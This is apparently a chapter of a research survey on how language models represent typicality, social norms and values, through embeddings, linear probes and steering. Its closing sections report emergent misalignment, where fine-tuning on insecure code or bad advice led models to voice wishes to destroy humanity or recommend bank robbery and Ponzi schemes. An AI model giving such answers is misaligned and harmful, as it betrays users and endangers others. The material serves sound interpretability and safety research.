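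Later studies of word probabilities found a similar partial match. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports positive correlations in nearly all of Rosch's categories. Encoder models, like people, were more certain about typical items, but decoder models were more certain about atypical ones. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) covers Italian, a rare exception to the reliance on English. It compared the probabilities of sentences naming two members of the same category. The models picked the more typical member more reliably when people clearly favoured it than when the two were close.

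### Typicality in embeddings

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, ran a much larger test, using embeddings instead of word probabilities. They digitised ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from two of Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's. They then took embeddings of these items from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion weights.

Shani and colleagues first checked whether the models' embeddings fall into the categories people use. They sorted the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories, using k-means, a standard procedure that groups items lying close together. They then compared these groups with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance. The starting embeddings, before any attention, scored about 0.45 on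 average, and the best layer of each model scored about 0.55. All the models did better than chance, so they separate categories such as birds and furniture reasonably well, though far from perfectly.

In a second check, on typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how closely each item's embedding pointed in the same direction as the embedding of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". They then correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most decoder models. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality than the starting embeddings. A model could thus clearly group both robins and penguins with birds, while its embeddings gave little indication of which is the more typical bird.

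### The compression formula

Shani and colleagues explain the gap by a trade-off. A category saves effort, because someone who knows that an animal is a bird already knows a good deal about it, but it also discards what makes each bird different. They score a grouping C of a set of items X with the formula

L = I(X;C) + β × (1/|X|) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

The first term measures how many bits an item's group gives about which item it is. If the groups have sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it equals log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ n log₂ n. It is 0 if all items are in one group and highest if each item has its own group. The second term measures spread as the squared distance between each item's embedding eᵢ and the average embedding ē of its group, averaged over all items. The weight β, which Shani and colleagues set to 1, determines how much spread matters. A lower L means a more efficient grouping.

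Suppose eight animals have one-dimensional embeddings. Robin, sparrow and eagle are at 0, and trout, cod, salmon and tuna are at 6. Penguin is at 4 because texts about penguins mention the sea, ice and swimming.

| Grouping | Information (bits) | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Each animal alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Four birds, four fish | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Three birds, and the penguin with the fish | 0.95 | 0.4 | 1.35 |

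The most efficient of these groupings classifies the penguin as a fish. In the real data, the groups that k-means formed from the models' embeddings always had a lower L than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

The example also suggests a less interesting explanation, which is that k-means searches for groups with as little spread as possible, and spread is the second term of the formula. People did not form their categories to minimise distances in an embedding space, so human categories would nearly always have a higher L, whatever the models had learned. A low L also does not seem to make a model more capable, since Shani and colleagues found no correlation between L and scores on a general knowledge exam. The weak typicality correlations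 are therefore a more solid result than the claim about compression.

### Small encoders and large decoders

Surprisingly, the study found that model size hardly mattered. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 on the category test, matching or beating models about 100 times larger. Even the much older Word2vec rivalled the best layers of modern language models. On typicality, encoder models and older word vectors mostly scored 0.25 to 0.40, higher than nearly all the decoders.

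Shani and colleagues suggest that understanding language and producing it may need different architectures, but their comparison can't establish this because BERT and models like Llama differ in training objective as well as design. BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while Llama learns to predict the next word. Shani and colleagues think these training objectives probably explain the models' different results on typicality. Word2vec's good results also support this explanation, since it isn't a transformer.

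They also followed one decoder model, OLMo-7B, through 57 snapshots of its training. Its agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45, about 80% of its final level, in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. Agreement then improved only slowly, while the layer that best separated the categories moved from the 29th to the 23rd. Broad categories seem to be among the easier things to learn from text.

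### Is an embedding the right place to look?

A low correlation between embeddings and ratings can mean that a model contains little information about typicality, or that it stores the information in another form. There are reasons to suspect the second. Shani and colleagues compared items with the name of the category, but "bird" also occurs in phrases like "bird flu" and "early bird", so its embedding may not be close to that of a typical bird. Rosch and Mervis had instead used the centre of the category's members. A decoder's starting embedding is also only the input to the layers above it. In the earlier experiment on Pythia, a measure that used units from the whole network matched people's similarity ratings far better than single-word embeddings did.

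The other option is to ask the model in words. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), a study of general statements such as "Birds fly", comes close to asking about typicality. The researchers asked models how likely a member of a category is to have a given feature, and how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category. Prototype theory derives typicality from these two facts about features. Over 64 statements, individual models' answers correlated with people's at between .38 and .85 for the first question and between .34 and .77 for the second. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models, reached .78 and .77.

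Models also do well when they rate whole sentences. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024), models rated the plausibility of sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, and the best correlations with people's average ratings were around 0.8 to 0.9. Plausibility and typicality are different properties, but they can vary together. "The bird flew to its nest" is both more plausible and more typical than "The penguin flew to its nest".

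A language model can rate sentences much as people do without grouping them in quite the same way. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. GPT-4's average ratings for each type of sentence correlated with the students' at about .60 to .90. The researchers then used the ratings to calculate which sentences each group treated as similar. In the first study, GPT-4's agreement with the students on these similarities was about .50 to .85, while two random halves of the students agreed with each other at .95 or more. Three Gemma models of different sizes showed largely the same pattern, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

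These studies use different models, items and questions from Shani's, so their higher figures don't refute the lower ones. But they make it risky to infer from a model's embeddings that it can't tell a typical bird from an atypical one. The natural next experiment would be to ask the same models, in words, to rate how typical the same 1,049 items are.

### What people mean by "normal"

The closest word to "typical" for describing behaviour is "normal", which is ambiguous in a way that "typical bird" is not. A normal amount of exercise could be the amount most people get or the amount they ought to get. Reiter's default rules covered only what usually happens.

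In 2017, the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe argued that normality is partly descriptive and partly prescriptive. On their account, people combine the two senses into "an undifferentiated notion of what is normal" rather than switching between them. *To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence* quotes that phrase as a warning to doctors. A doctor who tells a patient that her weight is "not normal" may mean it statistically, but the patient may hear a reproach.

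The review *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes the same mixture in moral judgment. When children aged 4 to 13 learned that a group commonly listened to one kind of music, they disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and gave reasons like "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries rated questionable acts, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable when they thought the acts were more common.

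An instruction to behave normally could mean doing what most people do or doing what they should do. An assistant that helps with tax returns would act differently depending on which was meant. If people intend a blend of the two, a model that had learned only what is common, or only what is ideal, would misunderstand them.

### Does a model's answer lean towards the ideal?

Bear, Knobe and others measured the blend in 2020. For each of 40 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, they asked people for the average, the ideal, and the first number that came to mind. In 29 of the 40 cases, that first number was on the ideal side of the average. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, put similar questions to GPT-4 and reprint the human figures for comparison. The table gives five of the quantities.

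| Quantity | People: average / ideal / first number | GPT-4: average / ideal / first number |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 3.38 / 1.63 / 2.87 | 3.36 / 1.85 / 3.25 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 6.69 / 7.84 / 7.32 | 7.4 / 7.7 / 3.2 |
| Calories a day | 2,226 / 1,900 / 1,859 | 2,400 / 2,000 / 3.7 |
| Percentage of students cheating in an exam | 33 / 2.17 / 19.5 | 67.3 / 0 / 3.35 |
| Percentage of students drinking under age | 35.8 / 13.7 / 33.0 | 32.6 / 0 / 5.15 |

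GPT-4's first number was on the ideal side for 24 of the 36 quantities it answered consistently, and Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that it has a "value bias" like people's. But its first number was between 2 and 4 for 25 of the 36, including an implausible 3.7 for calories eaten in a day. Because the ideal is usually lower than the average, small numbers tend to land on the ideal side, and answering 3 to every question would have done so 26 times. The direction of GPT-4's leanings was also almost uncorrelated with the direction of people's (−0.02).

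*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a reason for such answers. When the researchers asked models to choose at random among equally likely options, more than 94% of the calls produced the same option, though the models could describe the correct distribution in words. Asking a model for "the first number that comes to mind" may therefore reveal little more than the number it produces most often.

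Another of Sivaprasad's experiments avoids this problem by using an invented hobby called "glubbing". GPT-4 saw a list of the weekly hours 100 people spent on it, which averaged about 45. In one version, the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it. In another, the prompt described it as harmful and gave better grades to people who did less. GPT-4 reported the average roughly correctly in both. When asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers averaged 46.7 when glubbing was healthy and 36.5 when it was harmful. The shift disappeared when the grades were missing or random. This is better evidence that information about what is good can move a model's answer away from what is common, at least when the prompt stresses that information.

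They also asked GPT-4 to rate short descriptions, such as one of a 30-year-old high-school teacher who more or less knows her subject but is boring to listen to and not very fond of her job. GPT-4 rated how average each case was, how ideal, and how good or "prototypical" an example. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the prototype rating differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal. This resembles the human pattern, and GPT-4's and people's prototype ratings shifted in opposite directions in only two cases. However, a blend of average and ideal should fall between the two, and in six of the eight categories GPT-4's mean prototype rating was higher than both. Part of the shift may reflect a general tendency to give higher scores on the prototype questions.

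### Predicting what people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested models' grasp of prescriptive norms on a larger scale. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, flirting and belching, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. Each of 555 Americans (the matching number is a coincidence) rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving each scenario about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average American rating.

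| Model | Average error on the 0–9 scale | Share of people with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The models had to judge each behaviour by its setting, which they could not have done from a list of good and bad acts, and they were usually right. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and GPT-5's for 91%, though GPT-5's average error was larger. This is possible because a model that rated every scenario one point too high would account for all of the variation and still be off by a point each time.

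The comparison with individuals is less impressive than it sounds, because the people and the models had different tasks. Suppose half of the participants rate praying aloud on a bus at 3 and the other half at 7. The average is 5, so each participant has an error of 2, even though all of them reported their own view accurately. A model that answers 5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared norm, which is plausible for belching in church but less so for praying on a bus. They also averaged five answers from each model, while each person answered once. The average of ten participants would probably beat most individuals too. The study does establish that these models can estimate an average American judgment to within a point for a wide range of ordinary behaviour.

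When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between .29 and .60. All four rated mumbling at the cinema between 1.0 and 1.9, far below people's rating of 4.0. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models relied on mumbling's generally bad reputation and missed that it is the considerate way to talk during a film. All four rated kissing at the cinema too high, perhaps because novels and films often include it but say little about the people sitting behind the couple. Three models underrated reading in church, which people may have taken to mean reading a hymn or a prayer. In these cases, the models seem to have judged a behaviour by what it is usually like and adjusted too little for the place.

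### Alignment training and what people really do

Knowing what people approve of is different from knowing what they do. Training on people's preferences among answers, often called alignment training, may favour answers that describe decent and sensible behaviour. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether this training makes a model worse at predicting real behaviour.

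Researchers compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version with alignment training. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrank over time. In another, a buyer decided each round whether to believe a seller who profited from every sale. The researchers gave each model the game so far, recorded the probability it assigned to "accept" or "reject", and correlated this with what people chose.

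The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, or nearly ten to one. Format does not explain the gap, because base models still won about five to one when both models received the same plain text, and also when both received the chat format that only the aligned models had trained on. Explicitly asking the aligned models to predict what a human would do did not help either. Shapira and colleagues think that the aligned models predict too much fair and cooperative behaviour. In long games, people bluff, hold grudges and punish opponents for what happened several rounds earlier.

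The result reversed in simpler settings. Aligned models won about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the long games, before the players had any history. In the single-round games, their predictions were closer to what game theory recommends, and people's choices were fairly close to it too. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. Alignment training seems to move predictions towards what people should do, which makes them more accurate when people roughly do that and less accurate otherwise.

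This also helps explain the results on social norms. The models Strimling tested all had alignment training, yet they predicted ratings of appropriateness extremely well. Those ratings measure what people approve of, and the scenarios have no history. A model could correctly estimate that Americans disapprove of using a phone on a date and still badly underestimate how many of them do it. Sivaprasad's study tested GPT-4 but no base model, so it doesn't show where a lean towards the ideal comes from. It could come from alignment training, or from texts in which people already mix the common with the good.

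### When a remark implies that something is unusual

People rarely state what is normal, but they constantly rely on it. If someone says, "Anahita thanked her boss. And hey, guess what, she meant it!", the listener concludes that Anahita usually doesn't mean it. A listener who didn't know that people generally mean it when they thank their boss would learn only that Anahita meant it this time.

Chi, Choi and colleagues studied this kind of inference in about 900 people and 28 model set-ups (*Hey, guess what*, 2026). They assembled 2,354 events, each with a typical sequel (such as "she meant it") and a less typical one (such as "she was in tears"). One group of people rated how likely the sequels were in general. Another group read short dialogues and rated how likely the sequel was for the person in question.

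When the speaker added "And hey, guess what" before mentioning a typical event, people lowered their estimate of how often it happened. The effect was stronger for snide remarks, such as the one about Anahita. Without those words, people raised their estimate, taking "She meant it" as a sign that she often means it. Mentioning an atypical event raised the estimate with or without those words. For example, someone who hears that Anahita cried when she thanked her boss will think it a little more likely that she cries on such occasions.

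Only six of the 28 set-ups reliably made both kinds of inference, and four of those were larger models that reasoned step by step before answering. Chi and colleagues trace the failures to the earlier step of judging which events are typical, where the models often disagreed with people. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning exceeded 0.4 for both kinds of sequel, at 0.43 and 0.51. Most models also changed their answers when the same question included names and a line of dialogue. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave matching answers more than 80% of the time for both kinds of sequel.

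Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is when one answer dominates. If people and a model each call 90% of the typical sequels likely, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The human standard was also rough, since each verdict came from three people. At least two of the three called the typical sequel likely and the other sequel unlikely, as the researchers had intended, for only about 36% of the new events. The inconsistency between two versions of the same question is harder to excuse, because it doesn't depend on the human ratings.

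The contrast with Strimling's near-perfect scores has several plausible causes. Strimling's scenarios range from drinking water in a park to fighting in church, so a model can be slightly wrong about each and still get the overall order right. Each of Chi's pairs contains two events that could both easily happen, and a model has to tell which is common. Strimling's questions also concern what people approve of, while Chi's concern how often things happen. Shapira's games suggest that judging frequency can be harder for models with alignment training, though Chi's base models did not do well either.

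### Whose normal is it?

Strimling's participants all lived in the United States, and the prompt asked the models to estimate American ratings. The participants were balanced by age, gender, education and politics, so their average ratings are a fair summary of American views. Strimling and colleagues cite a 33-nation comparison that found everyday norms vary, and warn that models may do worse on societies culturally distant from the United States. Chi and colleagues also recruited only Americans, because their events mention things like Thanksgiving and Home Depot, a chain of hardware shops. A high score on either test is therefore evidence that a model can judge American norms, but little evidence that it can judge norms elsewhere, such as when to take off one's shoes in Osaka.

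A small experiment on temperature shows how a local standard can become a model's default. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) tested RoBERTa, an encoder model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was given sentences like "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and scored on how strongly it accepted "It is warm" or "It is hot". The scores for "hot" were roughly the square of those for "warm". Zadeh had modelled "very" as squaring, so the model treated "hot" much like "very warm". When the sentence didn't name a unit, the scores closely resembled those for Fahrenheit, which Misra and Rayz attributed to American text in the training data. Even when the sentence specified Celsius, the model leaned more towards "cold" than "hot" at 50 degrees, a temperature that is chilly in Fahrenheit but dangerously hot in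 Celsius.

Models can make the same error with norms, where it is harder to notice because norms have no units. Delphi labeled eating with the left hand "normal" in India, applying a default from one place even though the input named another. A user who doesn't name a country will probably get the default without knowing it.

Naming the group may not be enough. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reviews attempts to use models in place of survey respondents. The simulated groups differed from each other less than real groups do, and the answers leaned towards the views of particular sections of the population. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that alignment training adds to this by narrowing the range of opinions a model expresses. A model might therefore represent the norms of Cairo and Chicago as different and still produce answers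 for the two cities that are too similar.

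## The search for value concepts inside language models, from 2022

A language model's answers give incomplete evidence of its concepts, so researchers have also looked for value concepts in its internal activity. They mostly study small and medium-sized open models, because measuring and changing a model's activity requires access to its weights.

### How a probe finds a value direction

Each layer of a language model turns every word of a text into a list of numbers, the contextual embedding that attention produces. Call this list h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from h alone whether a concept is present. To build one for benevolence, a researcher collects some texts that express benevolence and some that don't, runs them through the model and records h for each. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains a single unit on the recorded lists:

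P(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a starting number. The dot means multiplying each number in w by the matching number in h and adding the products. σ is the usual S-shaped function. Training adjusts w and b until P is near 1 for the benevolent texts and near 0 for the others.

The probe is undecided wherever w · h + b = 0. If h has two numbers, these points form a straight line that separates the two classes. Moving along the line leaves the total unchanged, while moving at right angles to it changes the total fastest. The weights w point in exactly that direction, so dividing them by their length gives the value direction:

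v = w / ‖w‖

Suppose training ends with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so v = w/5 = (0.6, 0.8). A text with h = (1, 0) gets a total of −2 and a score of 0.12. Adding 0.84v to h gives about (1.50, 0.67), which has a total of 2.2 and a score of 0.90.

Researchers can make the same change inside a running model, which is called steering. They replace h with h + εv at one or more layers, where ε sets the strength of the change, and run the remaining layers as usual. If the model's answers become more benevolent, the direction can influence what the model does.

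### What probing and steering can show

A probe that succeeds on new texts shows that a layer's activity carries information about the concept in a simple form. The texts must be new because a probe can nearly always separate a small training set perfectly, even if someone labelled it at random. This is true of 200 texts in Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta that uses 4,096 numbers per word at each layer. A probe may also succeed by detecting something that merely occurs alongside the concept, such as mentions of blood if all the cruel texts contain them.

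Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept are that part of the network responds to the concept and that changing that part alters the output, and a probe tests only the first.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's answers, but a strong push may move h to values it never takes in normal use, so that the answers show how the model reacts to an unusual disturbance. An equally strong push in a random direction is a useful control because it shows how much of the change any disturbance would cause. Researchers can also remove the direction by replacing h with h − (h · v)v. If the behaviour disappears, the model was relying on something in that direction. Otherwise, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. None of these tests shows whether a model's concept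 matches people's, which requires a comparison with human judgments.

### The moral direction in BERT

An early search of this kind used the encoder model BERT. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed an embedding for each. They then used principal component analysis, rather than a probe trained on labels, to find the direction along which the embeddings were most spread out. This direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation, and the good and bad actions lay towards opposite ends of it.

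They could then score any phrase by its position along the direction. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with yes-or-no answers from 29 students and 0.79 with answers from 234 people recruited online. In the table, −1 means everyone answered no, or BERT gave its most negative score, and 1 means everyone answered yes.

| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
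| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

BERT's moral direction scores "killing time" sensibly, so its scores don't depend only on alarming verbs. But it gives eating meat almost the same score as eating humans, and scores helping old people as close to neutral. When the verbs were chosen at random, the main direction accounted for only 14.73% of the variation on average, and its scores correlated moderately with people's or not at all. Researchers can therefore find the moral direction if they already know roughly which actions are good and bad, but it is not the most prominent feature of BERT's embeddings in general.

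Schramowski and colleagues also used the scores to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. Without the filter, GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in ten attempts for 71% of the prompts that already leaned toward toxicity. A medium filter setting reduced this to 31%. Because the filter scores GPT-2's text from outside the model, the result doesn't show whether either model uses a moral direction of its own.

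### Controlled value vectors

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, steering a model with directions for ten values. The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: achievement, stimulation, hedonism, self-direction, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism.

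Jin and colleagues first had trouble with their training texts. When they asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express "security", the positive examples were full of words like "online", "digital" and "financial". Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts, 22 were missing from the corresponding list for the negative texts. A probe trained on these texts would partly detect computers and money. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the character acted on the opposite value in the same situation. This reduced the unshared words to eight, most of which, such as "safe" and "secure", concerned the value itself. A hundred such pairs per value were enough to train the probes.

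They trained a probe for each value at each layer, using the formula given above, and calculated the smallest push that would raise the probe's score to a chosen target P₀:

ε = (σ⁻¹(P₀) − w · h − b) / ‖w‖

In the benevolence example, a target of 0.9 means adding (2.2 + 2)/5 = 0.84. A separate program, which they call a gate, switches the steering off when a question is unrelated to the value. They steered every layer where the probe was more than 90% accurate, except the last five, where changes made the text less fluent.

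The main test used Llama-2-7b-chat and 100 questions per value, each describing a situation in which the model could favour the value or not. Three people judged a sample of the answers and found that the steered model favoured the intended value 79 to 87% of the time. The rate was 30 to 43% when the model was instead told to play a person with that value, and 47 to 52% with an older steering method. The new method also worked when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value.

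Steering harmed other abilities. On four subjects from a general knowledge exam, the model's score fell from 0.476 to 0.272 without the gate, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. With the gate, it scored 0.455. The gate solves this problem for questions about astronomy, but not for questions where both the value and factual knowledge matter, such as whether a medicine is safe for a child.

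The results are good evidence that the directions can control which value an answer favours. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches its answers, because Jin and colleagues altered many layers at once until the probes gave high scores. Removing the directions would better test whether the model's answers depend on them.

The value vectors also differ from the human pattern in how they relate security and self-direction. Schwartz's theory treats these values as opposed, but their vectors tended to point in similar directions, as did the vectors for values the theory groups together, such as conformity and tradition. One possible reason is that the positive texts for both security and self-direction describe admirable people, so each vector may partly record general approval.

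### From abstract values to decisions

A model might connect "curiosity" with "a desire to learn" and still fail to recognise curiosity in a story. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained only on abstract descriptions also responds to concrete cases. They used six open models, each with about 3 to 9 billion weights, and tested ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

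For each value, they generated 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones, and expanded each into a short interpretation. GPT-4o then rated every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind in context. They trained a probe at every layer to predict these ratings, minimising

average of (y − P(h))² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

where y is the rating. The second term penalises large weights, so that the probe relies on as few of the numbers in h as possible. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers.

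Zhang and colleagues then applied the best probe for each value to three kinds of text: new abstract descriptions, accounts of events, and reasoning about decisions. One event account describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, without using the word "curiosity". For all three kinds, each probe scored texts about its own value higher than texts about the other nine. Because the unrelated training sentences described things like a breeze and wildflowers, a probe could have learned only to tell abstract language from description, but such a probe would not distinguish curiosity from courage.

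Steering gave a more mixed result. When the researchers pushed a model's activity towards a value, the model judged more events relevant to that value and more often picked the option that expressed it, such as searching for treasure instead of going home safely. Pushing the other way had the opposite effect. But neither push changed the model's judgments of whether an abstract description concerned the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be "stable anchors" in the model.

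A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the model was already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions, whereas they had excluded events about which it was too certain. Suppose a push adds 1 to the total that goes into the S-shaped function. A probability of 0.50 then rises to 0.73, but one of 0.99 rises only to 0.996. The push could therefore change the total equally in both cases but noticeably change the probability only in the first. To test whether abstract concepts are stable, researchers would need abstract descriptions about which the model is as uncertain as it is about the events.

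The study shows that information about a value takes a similar form in definitions, stories and decisions. A machine needs this consistency to apply a general instruction to a new case. The study doesn't show that the boundaries of a value in the models match those people draw, because GPT-4o supplied the ratings and the outside check compared the probes with three more language models.

### Stated values and rated actions

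Many researchers study a model's values without looking inside it. They give it a questionnaire and call this "probing" too, though it involves no linear probe. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, checked how reliable this is with 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They used models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz families and compared three ways to score an answer:

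- The probability that the model gives to the letter of each option, such as "A".
- How well the model predicts the option written out in full, such as "A. Strongly agree".
- The share of ten generated answers that choose the option.

All three methods gave noticeably different results when the researchers changed the wording of the instructions, reversed the order of the answer letters or replaced them with numbers. Scoring the full option was the most stable method, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Some differences had a purely technical cause. Language models treat "A" with and without a space before it as different items, and in some cases counting the wrong one changed the top answer to more than half of the questions.

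Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model's questionnaire answers predict how it rates actions. For a question about the importance of family, one scenario describes a person whose spouse suggests that elderly parents move in. The person could agree and prepare a room or suggest an assisted living facility nearby, and the model rated both actions. The correlation between stated values and action ratings was usually only 0.1 to 0.3. It reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models and was absent or negative for some of the weaker models.

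This result is compatible with the steering experiments, in which changing a value direction changed decisions. Those experiments test what happens when someone amplifies a direction, whereas the questionnaire tests whether a model's ordinary answers in one format predict its answers in another. A model can have an internal direction for family loyalty that affects its choices when amplified, even if its usual choices depend mostly on other things.

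The low correlations also have more mundane causes. Someone who cares deeply about family may sincerely think that a nearby facility is best for their parents. GPT-4-turbo wrote the scenarios, and without people's answers for comparison, we don't know how high the correlations should be. The ratings are also only verbal responses, so the study doesn't show how a model would act if it had to arrange the move. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat a questionnaire score as a measure of how a model will behave.

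### Training on insecure code

Surprising evidence about value concepts came from an experiment on insecure code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code.

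*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, as were about 50% of those from the newer GPT-4.1. Some answers expressed misogyny or a wish to destroy humanity. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, the figure was 4.7%. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls for this experiment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure answers when the user's request gave a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. The model learned to produce the same insecure code with or without the legitimate purpose, so the code alone can't explain the change. The code's role in the conversation differs, because secretly adding a flaw to a customer's program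 betrays the customer, while writing the same flaw for a security class helps the student.

Giordani compared how training on the same answers would change the model's weights under each kind of request. The changes were unrelated or opposed. Part of the opposition may come from the calculation, which subtracts an average before comparing the changes. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly parallel, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The comparison still shows that the stated purpose affects what the model learns, as the controls had suggested.

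Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect does not depend on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics or science. Each set caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

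### One broad concept of good and bad?

One possible explanation for the spread from bad advice about brakes to advice about robbing banks is that the model has a single broad concept, roughly of good and bad conduct, that it applies to code, medicine and money alike. Training could teach the model a narrow rule, such as "give bad advice about cars only", but it may be easier to shift the whole model towards the bad end of a distinction it already makes. This would also explain the result of the control with a legitimate purpose, since writing code for a security class is not bad conduct.

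There is some evidence that models trained on different harmful data represent misalignment in similar ways. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared such models by subtracting each one's average activity during aligned answers from its average activity during misaligned ones. The resulting directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction from one model could also be used to suppress misalignment in another.

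Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also share internal components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and looked for the attention heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction. Three heads out of 368 were in the top five for all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model, and compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers.

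| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. The shared heads could also partly substitute for one another when the researchers moved their output between models. These are better tests than a probe alone because they change parts of the model and measure the effect. However, the table covers only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. All three models also started from the same small model, and the researchers used example answers from the medical model to find every direction, which probably increased the overlap.

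Drake and Eberstadt looked for a direction that existed before the harmful training. They took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its early training on text. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The increase is small, but it suggests that both models had already learned something like this distinction from ordinary text. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

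### Rival readings

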